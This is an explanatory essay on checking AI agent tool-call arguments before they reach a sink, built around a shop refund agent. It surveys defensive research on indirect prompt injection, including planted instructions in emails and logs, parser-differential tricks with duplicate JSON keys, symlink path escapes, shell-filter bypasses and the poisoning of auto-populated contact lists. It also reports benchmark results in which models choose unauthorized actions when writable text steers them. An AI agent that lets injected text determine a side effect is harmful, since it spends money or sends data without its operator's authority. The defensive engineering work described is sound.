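# Validators for AI Agent Tool Arguments: Checking Form, Trusted Records and Effects

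## What a tool-argument validator decides

A tool-argument validator is ordinary program code that accepts or rejects a value proposed by a language model before any other program acts on it. Validators are used in AI agents, which use language models to perform tasks such as sending mail, editing files, querying databases or moving money. An agent does this by requesting that a surrounding program run a function. The request, known as a tool call, names the function and supplies its arguments, usually as JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values.

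Suppose a shop's support agent reads customers' emails and can call one function, `refund(order_id, amount)`. A customer paid $80 for an order, and the shop has already refunded $50 of it. The shop's rule is that total refunds on an order can't exceed what the customer paid. Then a new email arrives about the same order.

### From model to sink

The program that runs the agent, called the host, gives the model a description of `refund` with the name and type of each argument. It also puts the shop's instructions and the new email into the model's context, the text the model takes as input. The model then produces a JSON object with the function name, an order number and an amount. The host parses the object and passes the two arguments to the payment service, which transfers the money out of the shop's account. The payment service is the sink, the endpoint where a call takes effect. File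 writes, database statements and shell commands are also sinks. Because the model only proposes the refund and the host carries it out, a validator can check the arguments after the host parses them and before they reach the sink.

Writable context is text the agent reads that an attacker can write or influence. It includes emails, which anyone can send, as well as web pages, bug reports, build logs and messages from other agents. An attacker who plants instructions or false facts in such text can steer the agent's next call without access to the agent itself. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues for it. The preprint's system, also called Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), checks an agent's calls at the last point before the sink.

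Parsing does not help here, because an amount is a number whoever chose it. Santos-Grueiro uses the phrase "authority laundering" for cases where text that should count only as evidence ends up determining a side effect. An agent may properly use a build log to learn which file failed, but the log should not also determine which database function the agent runs or mark a change as approved. Arguments that select, authorize or set the terms of a side effect are protected fields, and both arguments of `refund` are protected.

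In the same preprint, four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) wrote 240 complete call objects from task text. All 240 parsed, but 45 put an unauthorized value into a protected field and 16 proposed a call that was not authorized at all. In tests where models chose between an authorized and an unauthorized action, putting the field policy in the prompt cut unauthorized choices from 196 to 67 out of 300 for open-weight models, and from 85 to 0 out of 400 for commercially hosted ones. Santos-Grueiro wrote these cases to tempt the models, so the proportions don't indicate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, and the zero comes from one archived run. The results do show that a correctly parsed call can contain an unauthorized value, and that a prompt does not reliably enforce the policy.

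Security engineers encountered this failure long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy traced the loss to a program that had authority from two sources, its own permission and its user, and had no way to specify which one it was using. The support agent is in much the same position, because its power to pay comes from the shop and its arguments may come from a stranger.

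Hardy also considered having the compiler check the file name, but rejected the idea because the directory held other sensitive files, new ones would appear, and some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and authorize its use, so that no name needs checking. Hardy's objections also apply to a validator that uses a list of forbidden names. A validator that starts from a record of what this particular customer's request may touch is closer to using a capability, though it still has to interpret a name.

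Two other old ideas help determine where validators belong and what they should allow. The first is complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." For an agent, every route to a side effect must pass through the check. A refund validator does little good if a retry job or a second client library can reach the payment service directly. They were also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. The second idea is controlled release, or declassification, from information-flow security, a field that tracks which inputs could have influenced a value. Strict tracking would forbid any use of the customer's email in a refund, so a workable system needs exceptions. Santos-Grueiro requires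 each exception to specify the information, its destination and the authority behind it, a requirement drawn from this literature, including a 2009 article by Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands.

### Three predicates

Validators fall into three classes according to the test they apply. Here, *v* is the proposed value, which may be one argument or several together. The trusted snapshot, *s*, is the recorded state of the sink (the account, repository or registry) that the validator checks against.

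- A syntactic validator accepts *v* if *v* ∈ *L*, where *L* is a permitted language: the set of values with the right type, range, length, pattern or grammar.
- A trusted-lookup validator accepts *v* if *R* confirms *v*, where *R* is a record that the attacker cannot write.
- An effect-bounding validator accepts *v* if effect(*v*, *s*) ∈ *A*, where effect(*v*, *s*) is what the sink would do with *v* in state *s*, and *A* is the set of allowed effects.

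A call can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose the shop's order numbers now have four digits. A four-digit number that belongs to no order has the right form but isn't in the order database. An order from before a renumbering has a five-digit number, which is in the database but fails the form check. Rejecting that number is a false block, since the call was legitimate.

An argument can also pass a check of its form and fail a check of its effect, or the reverse. A grammatical database statement can delete a table. If the schema requires the number 20 and the model writes the text "20", the argument fails the form check, even if the payment service would have read it as the same permitted refund. Checks of records and effects can also give different results. For example, an agent that edits a code repository may try to write to the file that configures the automated tests.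 The file exists, so a lookup of its path succeeds, but the write can switch the tests off. A new page in the documentation folder appears in no record, but the policy may allow the agent to create it.

The three kinds of validator differ in what the code must consult. A syntactic validator needs only the value, so it stays correct until the format changes. A trusted-lookup validator also needs a record, and its reliability is limited by how current that record is and how well write access to it is controlled. An effect-bounding validator needs a model of how the sink interprets the value, and it fails wherever that model is wrong. These distinctions are practical rather than mathematical, since each predicate picks out a set of values that a programmer could in principle write down at any given moment and call a form check.

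Looking at what the code consults also helps classify borderline cases. MITRE, which maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a field that expects a colour and receives "boat". The value contains only allowed characters but breaks a business rule. If the schema contains a fixed list of permitted colours, the check that rejects "boat" is syntactic. If the colours are in a product table that staff update, the check is a trusted lookup, and it matters who can edit the table.

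Effect-bounding validators matter most for effect-bearing payloads, which are arguments that the sink interprets as instructions, such as a patch, an SQL statement, a shell command or a workflow file. Knowing where the text came from and that it parses doesn't establish what it will do. Santos-Grueiro treats such payloads as effect-bearing unless a validator for the relevant policy limits their destination, scope and effect.

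A value can satisfy all three predicates even when the agent should not have made the call. For example, the agent may call a refund tool when the customer only asked for a delivery date. CXI therefore requires separate authorization for the call itself, and it does not guarantee the quality of the agent's work.

### Where the division comes from

The three names come from one sentence in Santos-Grueiro's passage on validator assurance, where an audit of CXI's policies separates syntactic validators, trusted-lookup validators and "semantic/effect-bounding validators". The sentence does not define them, and none of the preprint's experiments compares one class with another. Once the validator has decided, CXI's gate ensures that the effect that runs is the one the validator authorized, but Santos-Grueiro leaves the validator's completeness as a separate obligation. A single author proposed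 the division in passing, so the case for it depends on whether it distinguishes things that an older scheme groups together.

An older scheme comes from OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes guidance on application security. OWASP's *C5* (2018) tells programmers to check syntactic validity and then semantic validity. Its example of a syntactic rule is that an account number must be exactly four digits. A value is semantically valid if it is acceptable for the application's function and context. For example, a start date must fall before an end date.

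OWASP's syntactic category carries over almost unchanged. Its semantic category is harder to place because it covers three different kinds of check. The date check needs only the two dates, so on the definitions above it is a syntactic check on a pair of values. Checking whether an account belongs to the person making the request requires a trusted record. Checking whether a database statement would delete rows concerns the statement's effect.

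Treating semantic checks as a single class may do little harm in a conventional web application, because the programmer usually knows that the context comes from the server's own session and database. But an agent's context can include an attacker's email, and "valid in context" doesn't specify whose context. Splitting the semantic class in two makes the designer either name a record that the attacker cannot write or work out what the sink will do. I think that is reason enough to prefer three classes for agents, even though little published argument supports them.

 

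Sources disagree about which checks count as syntactic. OWASP treats acceptable ranges as semantic. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) cites earlier work on a system named Acto that counts schema, type, range and pattern checks as syntactic. OWASP's *Validate All Inputs*, a checklist in its developer guide, lists range, length and canonicalization (turning different spellings of a value into one standard form) under a single heading for both syntactic and semantic validity. Under the definitions above, a fixed range is part of a value's form, while checking a limit that changes with an account's state requires a record or a calculation of the effect.

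Kim and colleagues also provide evidence from outside the study of agents that a correct form check can leave the important property unverified. They examined 75 publicly reported security incidents from 2014 to 2025 in which an input, token or software package passed the receiving system's checks and still contributed to a compromise. The checks had not established who was behind the artifact in 64 incidents, where it could reach in 62, what behaviour it would cause in 59, and whether an earlier assurance still held in 40. Most of the incidents involved several of these gaps at once. The researchers excluded six other incidents because the relevant check was absent or broken, so the sample contains only cases in which a working check missed something, and the counts cannot show how common such cases are among attacks in general.

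Their category of syntactic checks is wider than the one here because it includes digital signatures. Checking a signature against a list of trusted keys looks more like a trusted lookup. If so, the SolarWinds compromise, one of their cases, also shows a limit of lookups. The update's signature was valid, but it did not establish that the build process had produced the program from the intended source code.

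### What a specification contains

A validator needs more than a predicate. In CXI, it is part of a declassifier, which is trusted code that takes a candidate value from writable context. If the value passes, the declassifier issues it as a typed release, valid for one named destination. The model may propose the candidate but has no part in the decision. Santos-Grueiro lists six parts for each specification. The right-hand column below illustrates them for the refund agent's `order_id`.

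| Part | What it fixes | Illustration for `order_id` |
|---|---|---|
| Input scope | The sources that may supply a candidate | Emails in the current support conversation |
| Output type | The kind of value that comes out | One order number |
| Destination fields | The arguments that the value may fill | `order_id` in `refund`, and nothing else |
| Canonicalizer | The standard form of the value | The order number as the database stores it |
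| Validator | The test for acceptance | The order exists and belongs to this customer |
| Negative tests | Inputs that the validator must reject | A nonexistent order; another customer's order |

The canonicalizer runs before the validator so that the validator checks the same value the sink will use. If the sink acts on a different spelling, the approval doesn't cover it. The host therefore has to send only the canonical value onward, not the original string.

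A negative test passes only if the validator rejects its input, so a validator that rejected every order number would pass every negative test. A builder therefore also needs legitimate cases that the validator must accept. Santos-Grueiro looks for false blocks in a separate set of workflows, outside the specification. The preprint's deployment checklist also requires each release to specify the trusted snapshot, the policy version and the context of the action, among other items. Without them, a correct decision about an order could still be applied after the facts behind it had changed.

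The illustration also leaves out `amount`, which needs its own specification. No validator can check it from the number alone, because a refund that suits one order may be too large for another. CXI supports constraints that relate several fields of one action, checked against the same snapshot. For the shop, such a constraint must relate the order number, the proposed amount, the $80 payment and the $50 already refunded.

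## Checks on form: schemas, patterns and normalization

A check on form can reject a refund amount of "twenty", −20 or 2,000,000 without consulting the account, but it cannot establish whether the refund is still due. Hosts usually run such checks first, and later checks rely on them. For example, code that looks up an order needs its input to be a single order number rather than a list.

### From schema to verdict

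Tool builders mostly write these rules in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing which fields a JSON object may have and which values each field may take. Suppose the shop adds a third argument to `refund`, a reason that only feeds the monthly statistics. The schema could then look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}$", "maxLength": 4},
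    "amount":   {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 500},
    "reason":   {"enum": ["damaged", "late", "unwanted"]}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a validator that applies rules of this kind. Gecko is a simulator in which a model can try out tool calls on imitation tools before the agent uses the real ones. It is meant to improve calls, not to stop attackers, but a security gate would need much the same code.

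Gecko's server parses the call and matches it to an operation in an OpenAPI document, a standard description of a web interface that lists each operation and the schema of its arguments. A call to a tool that doesn't exist fails at this step. After that, all the rules come from the operation's schema.

Gecko next checks which fields are present. It rejects a call that lacks a required field, such as a refund without an amount, or contains a field the schema doesn't define. By default, JSON Schema accepts undeclared fields unless the schema's author sets `additionalProperties` to false, as in the example. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) examined the schemas of 5,778 tools on 106 servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools that other people host. Every schema accepted undeclared fields at the top level. A validator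 that follows such a schema will pass a field that nobody has reviewed, and whether the field does anything then depends on the sink. Setting `additionalProperties` to false is a simple fix. When the researchers did this in their tests, the validator denied all 207 recorded calls that contained an added field.

The type check compares each value with its declared type. Some libraries convert the text "20" into a number instead of rejecting it, which is harmless only if the host then passes on the number rather than the original text.

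The remaining rules restrict the value, with upper and lower bounds for numbers, a list of permitted values for `reason`, and limits on length and pattern for text. A JSON Schema pattern can match anywhere in the text, so without the `^` and `$` that mark the start and end, the pattern for `order_id` would accept a whole paragraph containing a four-digit number. The length limit is still useful with these markers because in some libraries `$` also permits a final line break. JSON Schema has no standard keyword for comparing two fields, so a rule that a start date must precede an end date requires a few lines of ordinary code.

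When a call breaks a rule, Gecko returns a message that identifies the failed constraint, and the model tries again. A security gate can do the same if it treats the corrected call as a new one. In CXI, repairing a protected field invalidates the evidence for the old value, and the model must generate the field again. If a library silently corrected a protected field after the check, the new value would go unchecked.

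Zhang and colleagues tested the validator on single-call tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark. It caught every syntactic error and passed every correct argument. Working code should catch every syntactic error, because the schema defines what counts as one, so the result confirms that the code applies the rules as written but can't show that the rules are good. An optional second check uses a language model to look for values that don't fit a field's written description, such as a company's name where the tool expects a stock ticker. On longer tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the full simulator reached 72.0% accuracy, a modest gain over the 70.5% it reached without either kind of argument check.

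When a tool has no OpenAPI description, Gecko has a language model write one from the tool's documentation, and ordinary code confirms only that the result is a valid OpenAPI schema. If the model leaves out an upper limit, the validator won't enforce one, which makes a simulator somewhat less accurate. A person should write or review any schema used in a security gate, because there the schema is part of the policy.

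### Canonical forms

Gecko's rules accept or reject a value without changing it. Many sinks accept several spellings of the same value, and the builder has to add canonicalization for those sinks. For example, customers may write an order number as "4021", "#4021" or "4021" with a stray space. If *c* is the canonicalizer and *L* the permitted language, the validator accepts *v* when *c*(*v*) ∈ *L*, and the host sends *c*(*v*) to the sink.

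Applying a canonicalizer twice should give the same result as applying it once, so that *c*(*c*(*v*)) = *c*(*v*); otherwise the value can change again whenever another component normalizes it. Also, *c*(*v*) = *c*(*w*) should hold only if *v* and *w* mean the same thing to the sink. Stripping leading zeros would break this condition if 0421 and 421 were different orders. It is safer to reject an ambiguous spelling, such as the date 03/04/2026, than to guess its meaning.

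The canonical form of a file path depends on the file system as well as the path's text. Suppose an agent may write only inside a repository's `docs` folder, and the validator checks that the path begins with `docs/`. A path can include `..`, which moves up to the parent folder, so a path that begins in `docs` may end somewhere else. Code can collapse those steps, but it can't tell from the text whether the path contains symbolic links, which are file system entries that redirect to another location. If `docs/latest` links to a folder outside `docs`, the path `docs/latest/index.md` passes the check, but the agent writes outside the permitted folder. Collapsing the parent steps before following the links can also produce a different path from the one the operating system would reach.

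The validator therefore has to resolve the path as the file system would, following every link, then test whether the result is inside the permitted folder. That test should compare whole folder names, since `docs-internal` also begins with `docs`. If the file doesn't exist yet, the validator can resolve the folder that will contain it. CXI resolves paths against the recorded state of the repository and rejects patches that leave the permitted area through parent steps or links. This check goes beyond form because it depends on the file system as well as the text, and its result may be wrong if someone changes a link afterward.

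### When the model provider enforces the schema

Some providers apply the schema while the model is generating text, which is called schema-constrained decoding. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the provider's software rules out every token that could not continue a valid object.

OpenAI introduced JSON mode in 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) acknowledged that JSON mode did not guarantee that output would match a particular schema, and announced a feature whose output follows a JSON Schema the developer supplies. OpenAI's guide to that feature, *Structured Outputs*, recommends it over JSON mode wherever possible.

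The guarantee covers only what the provider's version of the schema language can express. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *OpenAI structured outputs* that OpenAI supported only a subset of JSON Schema at launch. Developers had to forbid undeclared fields and list every field as required, which is good practice in a validator anyway. Two years later, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested a schema that used `oneOf`, a keyword for choosing between alternative formats. OpenAI's strict mode rejected all 80 requests that used the schema, although its default mode accepted it.

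Constrained decoding applies only while the model is writing the call, so it can't catch changes a gateway makes on the way to the host. It also enforces whatever schema it receives, including one from an untrusted tool server. The host should therefore keep its own copy of the approved schema and validate each call against it, even if the provider has already enforced a schema.

The model still chooses among the values a schema allows. Santos-Grueiro ran the commercially hosted models with enforced output formats, using strict JSON schemas for OpenAI's and Google's models and a forced tool call for Anthropic's. All 800 recorded outputs parsed, including the 85 that contained unauthorized choices.

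### What a form check is enough for

Malformed calls are common enough to justify checking for them. In Santos-Grueiro's benchmark of code-editing agents, which used open-weight models, 73 of 400 episodes failed because the model's output did not parse. The task fails if the host rejects such output, but a host that guesses what the model meant may carry out an action that nobody proposed.

A narrow format also excludes whole classes of input. A four-digit `order_id` has 10,000 possible values, and none of them can contain a sentence, a file path or a shell command. An attacker who writes the customer's email can still influence which value the model picks, but can't use `order_id` to pass text to a later program. This helps most with fields that the builder would otherwise leave as free text.

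A list of permitted values is a sufficient check if every value on it is acceptable in every call the agent may make. The shop can accept any of the three `reason` values from anybody, because a wrong one distorts a monthly figure at worst. An `approval_state` field would need a further check even if its only permitted values were "pending" and "approved". CXI rejects "approved" if the word came from writable context, because only a trusted approval record can justify it.

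### Valid calls without authority

Santos-Grueiro compared form checks with authority checks over 192 cases. In the raw condition, the model read trusted instructions and writable text together and could choose side effects directly. In the schema-only condition, its output had to match a JSON schema. In the CXI condition, each protected field also needed a trusted source or a typed release for that field. The figures are proportions between 0 and 1.

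| Outcome | Raw context | Schema-only output | CXI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writable text determined a protected field | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| The call used a malicious sink | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The host admitted the benign action | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Unauthorized execution | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The schema cut use of malicious sinks to zero, presumably because the fixed format left no way to name the attacker's sink, and the benign actions went through. However, unauthorized execution stayed at 1.000.

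These figures are compatible because Santos-Grueiro counts an execution as unauthorized if a protected value, an effect or the call itself reaches the sink without the authority that the policy requires, whether or not any harm follows. Suppose the model copies order number 4021 from an email and the host refunds it through the shop's own payment service. The sink is correct and the customer may well deserve the refund, but the execution is unauthorized because no trusted code confirmed that order 4021 belonged to the sender.

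On that definition, the schema-only condition was bound to get the score it did, because writable text determined a protected field in every case and a schema contains no information about where a value came from. Santos-Grueiro also wrote the cases and the policy, and fixed the expected outcomes before scoring, which helps explain why every figure is exactly 0 or 1. The baseline illustrates the difference between form and authority, but it doesn't estimate how often harmful calls pass a schema check in a deployed agent.

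Another of Santos-Grueiro's tests comes closer to measuring harm. It covered 48 episodes in a sandboxed coding environment, with risks planted in places such as bug reports and build logs. Checking only the schema let through all six unsafe actions, which the author had again devised, and so did running no check.

Checks on form have the same limit outside AI agents. In the Capital One breach, one of the incidents Kim and colleagues examined, the requests complied with the protocol, but this did not establish that they should reach the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal endpoint that can supply credentials. They also cite a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that input can pass syntactic validation and still be malicious.

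The refund agent has the same weakness. Another customer's order number has the right form, so making the pattern stricter won't catch it. To reject it, the validator needs a record of who owns the order.

### Text that the sink runs as a program

A schema classifies both a customer's note and a shell command as strings, but the sink that receives them may store one and run the other. Kim and colleagues give the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used logging library. The input was syntactically valid, but validation had not established that the library would log the text without acting on it. They also cite earlier work by Su and Wassermann, who traced command injection to the same mismatch, in which an application handles input as characters and an interpreter later handles it as commands.

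Some agents try to prevent this by searching each command for forbidden text. According to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), the security company Adversa AI found that attackers could bypass the command filters of ten of eleven agents because the filters and the shell interpret the same text differently. Adding more forbidden strings does not remove that difference.

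A form check is more useful for keeping program text out of the arguments. The tool can accept a choice from a short list, such as `run_tests` or `build_docs`, and a few narrow values instead of a command. Trusted code then constructs the command and passes the values as separate arguments, so that no shell interprets them. CXI takes this approach for commands and database statements when the set of possible requests is closed. The builder can then restrict each argument with an ordinary schema. This doesn't suit an agent whose job is to write patches or queries. Such an agent needs a validator that parses the payload and works out its effect.

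### One call, two readings

A correct check offers little protection if the sink reads the same input differently. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz explain that the JSON standard, RFC 8259, recommends unique names within an object but doesn't require them. When a name is repeated, some parsers keep the first value, some keep the last, and others reject the object. Parsers also differ in how they handle very large numbers, and software that applies a schema may or may not fill in default values.

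These differences can cause errors even without an attacker. Suppose `refund` has an optional `currency` field with dollars as the default. A model can leave the field out and still follow the schema. If the validator fills in dollars but the payment service uses the currency of the customer's account, the shop may approve a refund of 20 dollars and pay 20 pounds.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz found that the conditions for such errors are common. Under the providers' default settings, five of the six commercial models they tested left out an optional field in all 40 of their calls. Of 4,693 distinct tool schemas, 558 (11.9%) led to different arguments or verdicts depending on which software processed them, nearly always because some components fill in defaults and others don't. The study also showed that an attacker can exploit differences in how parsers read a call, so that a checker approves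 one call while a different one runs.

The researchers fix this by having the host parse each call only once. The host turns the original text into an object, including any argument that itself contains JSON text. It then keeps only the fields in the approved schema and fills in the defaults. The validator checks this object and the sink receives the same one, so the sink never interprets the original text.

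If the sink runs in another process, the host has to convert the object back to text before sending it. The host writes it in a canonical form, in which each name appears once and every component reads numbers the same way. It also attaches a cryptographic seal that covers the call and its identifier, and the receiving program verifies the seal before parsing anything. The log should record what the sink received, so that reviewers can see the call that ran.

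The researchers tried 7,412 crafted inputs against this design and several alternatives. With one pairing of checker and sink and no defence, 361 inputs caused an unapproved action. Strict schema validation reduced that only to 352, because nearly all of them were valid under the schema. Parsing the call once at the checker but forwarding the original text made no difference, because the sink still parsed that text itself. None of the inputs got past the shared parse, which also allowed all 1,120 ordinary calls from the commercial models.

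Santos-Grueiro also wrote CXI, so the two works are not independent, and the same researchers wrote both the inputs and the defence. The repair's design, which removes the second reading of the original text, supports it more strongly than the count does. The schema rules still have to run on the parsed object, because the version of the repair in the study checks no types and doesn't follow `oneOf`. An exact copy of a sealed call can run again within the seal's time limit unless the receiving program records which seals it has used. The host parses JSON text inside an argument only where the approved schema marks it as JSON. None of the schemas the researchers saw contained that mark, so operators would have to add it.

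## Checks against trusted records

For the refund agent, the shop's order database is the trusted record of who owns each order. A trusted-lookup validator can use it to check who owns an order as well as whether the order number exists.

### Three questions about one order

Suppose customers open a support conversation by logging in and pressing a help button beside an order. The shop's software then creates a ticket, which stores the customer's account number and the order number. With that ticket, the validator takes only a few lines:

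```python
def check_order(proposed, ticket, orders):
    key = canonical_order_id(proposed)
    order = orders.find(key)
    if order is None:
        reject("no such order for this customer")
    if order.customer_id != ticket.customer_id:
        reject("no such order for this customer")
    if order.id != ticket.order_id:
        reject("not the order in this ticket")
    return order.id
```

The code puts the proposed number into the database's standard form, looks it up, and stops the call if it finds nothing. A timeout or two matching rows should also stop the call, because neither confirms the number. The function returns the database's own copy of the order number for the host to send onward. The first two rejections return the same message because different messages would let a sender work out which order numbers exist.

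The first test shows that the order exists, which catches invented numbers and many copying errors. The second shows that the order belongs to this customer, and the third shows that it is the order this conversation concerns. A customer might have bought a coffee grinder that arrived broken (order 4021) and a lamp that works (order 4033). If the agent enters 4033 when the customer asks for a refund on the grinder, that number passes the first two tests, and without the third the shop refunds the lamp.

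An agent whose validator checks only that a record exists is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story. The shop's payment account can refund any order in the database, so finding an order shows only that the shop can refund it, not that the person writing in is allowed to request the refund.

Both values in each comparison have to be trustworthy. If the model filled in `customer_id` from the signature of an email, a stranger who knew a customer's name and order number could supply a matching pair. The account number should therefore come from the login. The third test is harder to apply when requests arrive as ordinary email, because no ticket links the conversation to an order. In that case, the shop can ask the customer to log in and choose from a list of their own orders, which gives the host an order number that nobody else's text has influenced.

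### Four kinds of record

A fixed allowlist, such as a list of the web domains an agent may contact, changes only when someone edits it. Like a schema's list of permitted values, it suits values that are acceptable in every task, because a match doesn't show who the value belongs to or which task needs it.

A live database or registry can confirm relationships as well as names. The order database links orders to customers, and a staff directory links employees to the payments they may approve. Santos-Grueiro's CXI checks each software package's coordinates, such as its name and version, against a trusted view of the registry. The validator should query these records with its own read-only account, so that the agent cannot alter the answer.

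The task instruction can also serve as a record. If a member of staff types "refund order 4021", that establishes which order the task concerns, something a database often can't do. The same sentence in a customer's email to the support agent would confirm nothing, because the customer is not the user who sets the task. Even when a value appears in the instruction, the agent may use it in the wrong role. If the instruction is to forward Ana's message to Ben, a simple text search would accept either name as the recipient.

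Finally, software can build a list of values the agent used in earlier runs that appeared harmless. Nobody has to write this list by hand, but a match shows only that the value was normal in an earlier run.

### An allowlist built from earlier runs

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) builds and tests an allowlist of the last kind as the second of three layers. The first layer classifies each proposed call as allowed, blocked or ambiguous, based on the sequence of tool calls and where each argument came from. Only ambiguous calls reach the allowlist. The third layer, a language model, judges any calls that are still undecided.

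The allowlist stores triples of tool, argument and value, such as `send_email`, `recipients` and a colleague's address. The researchers named 21 sensitive arguments, and the list covers the 16 whose values come from a limited or slowly changing pool, including recipients, account numbers, passwords and product identifiers. It omits amounts and one-time passcodes, which differ from session to session. It also omits message bodies, file contents and web addresses because their values are new on almost every call.

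Let *W* be the allowlist. For the values *v* that belong to those 16 arguments, the second layer decides as follows:

- The call is ambiguous if any *v* ∉ *W*, or if any *v* is unverifiable.
- The call is also ambiguous if it has arguments but none of them is among the 16.
- Otherwise the layer allows the call.

The agent's own model fills in extra fields with the source of each value, and the host removes these fields before the tool runs. Because the model may be wrong or under an attacker's influence, ordinary code searches the named source for the value. A value is unverifiable if its source is unknown or untrusted, or if the named source does not contain it. Sequeira and Iqbal treat an email program's contact list as trusted and its inbox as untrusted.

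The condition on sources deals with a weakness of plain allowlists. In the researchers' data, one person's address is a proper recipient in some tasks. In another task, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, and a planted instruction tells the agent to email that same person. An allowlist must include the address for the legitimate tasks to work, but then it also lets the attack through. In Agent-Sentry's second layer, the address is on the list but came from an untrusted source, so the layer passes the call to the judge, which blocks it because the user never asked for an email.

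Sequeira and Iqbal say this weakness explains much of the difference between their system and Progent, an earlier one that restricts tools and argument values through written rules. On their data, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of legitimate runs. They prepared Progent's lists for the comparison themselves, using the legitimate runs in the same data.

The second layer never rejects a call. A builder who copies the lookup without the judge must either reject ambiguous calls or send them to a person, and both options have greater downsides than the published figures indicate.

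The rule can also let harmful calls through. The layer passes an email or a payment if the recipient is familiar and comes from a trusted source, regardless of the email's content or the payment's amount. Because the list stores values separately, the layer also lets a familiar file go to a familiar recipient, even if no earlier run sent that file to that person.

A list of past order numbers would be nearly useless for the refund agent, because a new order is never on it and any order on it has probably already been refunded. The method suits values that recur, such as the bank accounts of regular suppliers.

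The researchers tested the system on 5,380 recorded runs of seven agents, 2,081 of them successful attacks. They built the first two layers from four fifths of the runs and tested them on the rest, keeping all paraphrases of a task in the same set. With a first layer that used machine learning, the whole system allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. The allowlist settled only 0.8% of decisions in that version, because the first layer settled 96.1%. With hand-designed detectors instead, the allowlist settled 15.0% of decisions, and the system allowed 89.3% of legitimate runs and blocked 95.3% of attacks.

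These figures give little evidence of how accurate the lookup is, because the main experiments remove the judge or run it alone and don't isolate the allowlist. The lookup does add little delay. The first two layers together added less than 10 milliseconds to a run, while each call to the judge took 1.2 seconds.

The system allowed a smaller share of legitimate runs on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers built the layers from their own runs and tested them on tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two public benchmarks that expose agents to prompt injection. That share fell to 64.4% with machine learning and 79.1% with the hand-designed detectors, though the system still blocked more than 90% of attacks. In a typical task, the agent must read a file and pay the bill in it, so the correct account number comes from untrusted text and has no history of use.

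The abstract gives better figures for the same benchmarks (95.1% of legitimate runs allowed and 94.3% of attacks blocked), but those figures come from a version that the researchers built and tested on the same runs. When the researchers held out a fifth of the runs, the version with hand-designed detectors allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks.

### Targets tied to the task

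An agent that follows a link or pays a new bill often needs a value that isn't on any list. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) accepts some new values if code can connect them to the task. The system reduces each proposed call to a fixed set of facts, most of them yes-or-no, and applies written rules to those facts to determine whether the call may run.

Several of the facts are bindings, which tie a target to something the user mentioned or a trusted earlier step returned. For a download, code compares the link's host (the part of the address that names the server) with the hosts in the user's request and in trusted earlier output. For a document, it checks whether the address belongs to a document that the task legitimately uses. For a form, it checks whether the endpoint, or receiving address, is in a trusted set. A separate rule forbids sending passwords or other credentials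 to any endpoint outside such a set.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fetch the annual report from a company's website. The user gives the site's address but not the report's. The agent reads the site, finds a link and proposes to download the file. The link's host matches the one in the request, so the binding holds, even though the full address is not on any list. If the link pointed to an unrelated host, the comparison would fail, and ActGov would deny the call, ask for approval or escalate it, depending on the rule.

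The shop could use the same idea when a ticket doesn't name an order. The validator would accept an order number only if a lookup of the customer's account earlier in the same conversation had returned it. This limits the choice to the customer's own orders, but it doesn't establish whether the ticket is about the grinder or the lamp.

A matching host is weak evidence on a site where strangers can post, because a link in a comment has the same host as a link in an official notice. ActGov's same-site binding therefore also requires that the link not appear next to injected instructions. ActGov's catalogue lists the bindings for hosts, documents and endpoints as computed without a language model, but some rules combine them with labels for an argument's origin, which a language model supplies.

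Before deployment, a program called a solver searches for combinations of facts under which the rules would permit an action that violates a stated safety requirement. This can expose missing or contradictory rules, but not false facts. For example, if the trusted set contains an endpoint that now belongs to somebody else, the rules remain consistent and the agent may still send data there.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues developed the rules on half of the attack cases in AgentDojo and AgentDyn and tested them on the other half. A language model proposed the rules and people reviewed them. Across four models, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo and at most 0.7% succeeded on AgentDyn. Even without a defence, only 3.1% to 11.1% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the benchmark.

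The effect on ordinary work varied by model. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, the share of tasks completed when no attack was present fell from 87.8% to 75.5% on AgentDojo and from 76.7% to 60.0% on AgentDyn. With Qwen3.6-flash, it didn't fall on AgentDyn.

When the researchers applied the rules from one benchmark to the other, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn and 22.4% on AgentDojo. Several bindings concern particular services, such as invitations on GitHub or discount links in a shop, which may explain part of the drop in task completion. All these results are for the whole system, so they cannot show how much protection the bindings provide on their own.

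### When the record is wrong

Lookup code is usually simple, and most of its failures come from the record it checks. An attacker may be able to add entries to that record indirectly. For example, some email programs automatically add correspondents to the contact list, so a stranger could become a "trusted" contact by starting a conversation.

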